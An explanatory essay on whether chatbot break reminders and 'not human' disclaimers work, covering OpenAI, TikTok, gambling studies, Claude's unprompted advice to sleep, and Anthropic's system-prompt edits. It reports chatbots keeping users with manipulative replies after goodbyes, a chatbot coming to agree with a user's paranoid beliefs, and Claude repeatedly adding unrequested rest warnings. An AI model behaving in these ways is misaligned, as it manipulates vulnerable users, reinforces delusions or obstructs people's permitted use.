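
OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people leave ChatGPT after seeing a break reminder, whether they come back ten minutes later, or whether the ones who leave are the ones in trouble. In October 2025 it listed break reminders among its recent changes and reported large falls in undesired replies, but the reminders can't have produced much of that fall because they don't alter what the model writes.

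The best evidence from chatbot users concerns messages that encourage them to keep chatting. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies kept people in the app after they had said goodbye, so a few words at the moment of leaving can change what people do. This doesn't show that a polite break reminder in the middle of an absorbing chat can also influence them.

Evidence from other products is indirect and mostly discouraging. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Of the gamblers who saw a plain message, 0.67% stopped playing. A fuller message compared them with other players and addressed common false beliefs about gambling. About twice as many stopped after seeing it (1.39%), but nearly 99% kept playing.

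TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could continue by entering a passcode, so the limit worked much like a reminder. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024.

The most hopeful result comes from people who chose to be interrupted. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 people who had installed an app that makes them wait briefly before opening, say, Instagram, and then asks whether they still want to. They backed out 36% of the time. In a second experiment that tested the app's features separately, the delay and a button for backing out both helped, but a message inviting people to reflect did not.

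ChatGPT's break reminder, as OpenAI showed it, is a window with a message inviting people to reflect. It has no delay and no button for leaving, and users didn't ask for it. Interrupting someone who opens an app out of habit is not much like interrupting someone two hours into a conversation about a divorce, but the comparison suggests simple changes OpenAI could test, such as adding a delay or a button for leaving.

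### Telling lonely people that a chatbot isn't human

A break reminder that fails may do nothing, but some researchers object that reminding users the chatbot isn't human may do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that people who deliberately seek out a chatbot mostly know what it is already, so the notice tells them nothing new. It may also hurt isolated people by pointing out that what may be their only source of emotional support isn't a person.

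In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who backed the disclaimer requirement, accepts that users know they are talking to an AI but says they begin to treat it like a human anyway. On this view, the notice is meant to interrupt a growing attachment, even if it tells users nothing new.

Both sides therefore agree that the user isn't ignorant, but disagree about how a reminder affects someone who is attached to the chatbot. Bores's account seems most plausible early on, while the attachment is still forming, and the objection seems strongest for someone who has been talking to the same character for months. Both kinds of user would get the same notice every three hours. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo offer an argument and Bores an intuition, but neither side offers trial evidence. A trial would have to randomise the notices and measure loneliness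 as well as time spent chatting, with separate results for people who were isolated at the start.

Wording may matter as much as timing. "Not communicating with a human" is gentler than "unable to feel human emotion", and the chatbot could improve on both by making the point when it is relevant. In October 2025 OpenAI published a model reply to a user who prefers AIs to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply gives the same information as the legal notice, but in response to what the user has just said. However, the model has to produce it, possibly at turn 200, when its behavior may have drifted. A pop-up's wording is fixed.

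A break reminder can also appear at the wrong moment. In the same post, OpenAI gives a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the reply ends by encouraging the user to keep talking. A reminder could appear right below a reply like this. OpenAI has not said whether it withholds the reminder during a crisis.

### What a break leaves in place

Suppose a user has spent three hours with a chatbot that has come to agree that the neighbours are spying on them. A break reminder appears and the user clicks "Keep chatting". The reminder is part of the app's display and does not appear to change the conversation the model receives. The model then bases its next reply on the same 180 turns as before, including those in which it agreed with the user.

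If a user takes a break and returns to the same chat the next morning, its whole history is restored. The user may have slept or spoken to a friend, which could matter more than anything the company does to the text. Opening a new chat also gives the model a fresh start, apart from whatever the product's memory carries over. A reminder that suggested a new conversation, with a button to open one, would therefore combine a rest for the user with a context reset. OpenAI's reminder window, as published, does not offer that.

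Shortening a conversation still reduces the user's exposure to harmful replies, and does so slightly more than proportionally if replies get worse with length. In an invented chat where the share of harmful replies rises steadily from 2% at the start to 6% by turn 200, the user would see about eight harmful replies in all, but only about three if they stopped at turn 100. This benefit depends entirely on the person stopping, though, and people whose beliefs the chatbot is reinforcing are probably the least likely to want to.

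### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In May 2026, Claude was in the news for urging users, unprompted, to take breaks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people on Reddit had reported this over several months. Sometimes Claude only wished them a good rest, but it told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Some users found this thoughtful and others found it irritating, particularly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user reported getting the advice at 8:30 a.m.

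Several explanations circulated:

| Explanation | Who offered it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic built it in to protect users | Users | An Anthropic employee called it an unintended habit |
| Anthropic wants to save computing power | Users | No evidence; Quiroz-Gutierrez considers it unlikely |
| Claude repeats phrases that its training text contains in similar situations | Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford | Plausible but untested |
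| A hidden instruction influences it | Leo Derikiants, head of an AI research company | Untested; Fable 5's published prompt, from the following month, has no line on sleep |
| A nearly full context window prompts closing phrases | Derikiants | Untested |

The employee, Sam McAllister, wrote on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that Anthropic hoped to fix it in future models. He added that Claude often told him to sleep in the daytime and could be "too coddling at times", according to Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep*. The article also says that Anthropic regards the habit as a side effect of safety training, but McAllister is not quoted saying so. The habit and Anthropic's position that it was unintended are well documented, but the cause is not established. Derikiants himself said that a definitive answer would need research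 by Anthropic.

The wrong times may come from a timestamp that is not updated during the chat. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 includes a slot that the software fills with the current date and time. If the software fills it only when the chat begins, a conversation that starts at 11 p.m. and resumes after breakfast would still have the late-night time in its prompt. Updating the slot would require reprocessing all the text after it, which is a reason to leave it unchanged. Anthropic has not said how this works, or whether the models that people complained about in May had the same slot.

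Claude's advice, unlike a pop-up, becomes part of the conversation. Models tend to copy their own earlier replies, so one "get some rest" makes another more likely, which would fit the user who was told to go to bed three times. Unlike a timer, Claude also could not reliably tell how long the person had been chatting.

### The line Anthropic removed

For a while, Anthropic also gave Claude written instructions against keeping people in a chat. Its prompt for Fable 5, dated 9 June 2026, included a paragraph saying that Claude does not want to "foster over-reliance on Claude or encourage continued engagement". Claude was never to thank someone just for reaching out, never to ask them to keep talking, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. Anthropic left the paragraph out of the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September. It kept the rule about respecting a user who is ready to leave,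 so Claude still may not plead with them to stay, but the published prompt no longer includes an instruction against inviting users to keep talking.

Anthropic gave no reason for the change. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the two texts and offers a charitable guess, that the paragraph made Claude end conversations abruptly, and an uncharitable one, that it reduced use and lost Anthropic customers. It is also possible that the newer model behaves this way without being told, or that the rule moved into the blocks that Anthropic doesn't publish, as the rules on ending chats apparently did.

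A smaller edit may also lengthen conversations. The June prompt told Claude to avoid asking more than one question per reply, and the September prompt drops that limit. People often answer questions, so a model that asks more of them will tend to have longer conversations, whatever the reason for the change. But the September prompt also calls for shorter replies, and finding the edits' combined effect would require comparing the number of turns per conversation before and after 1 September, which Anthropic has the data to do.
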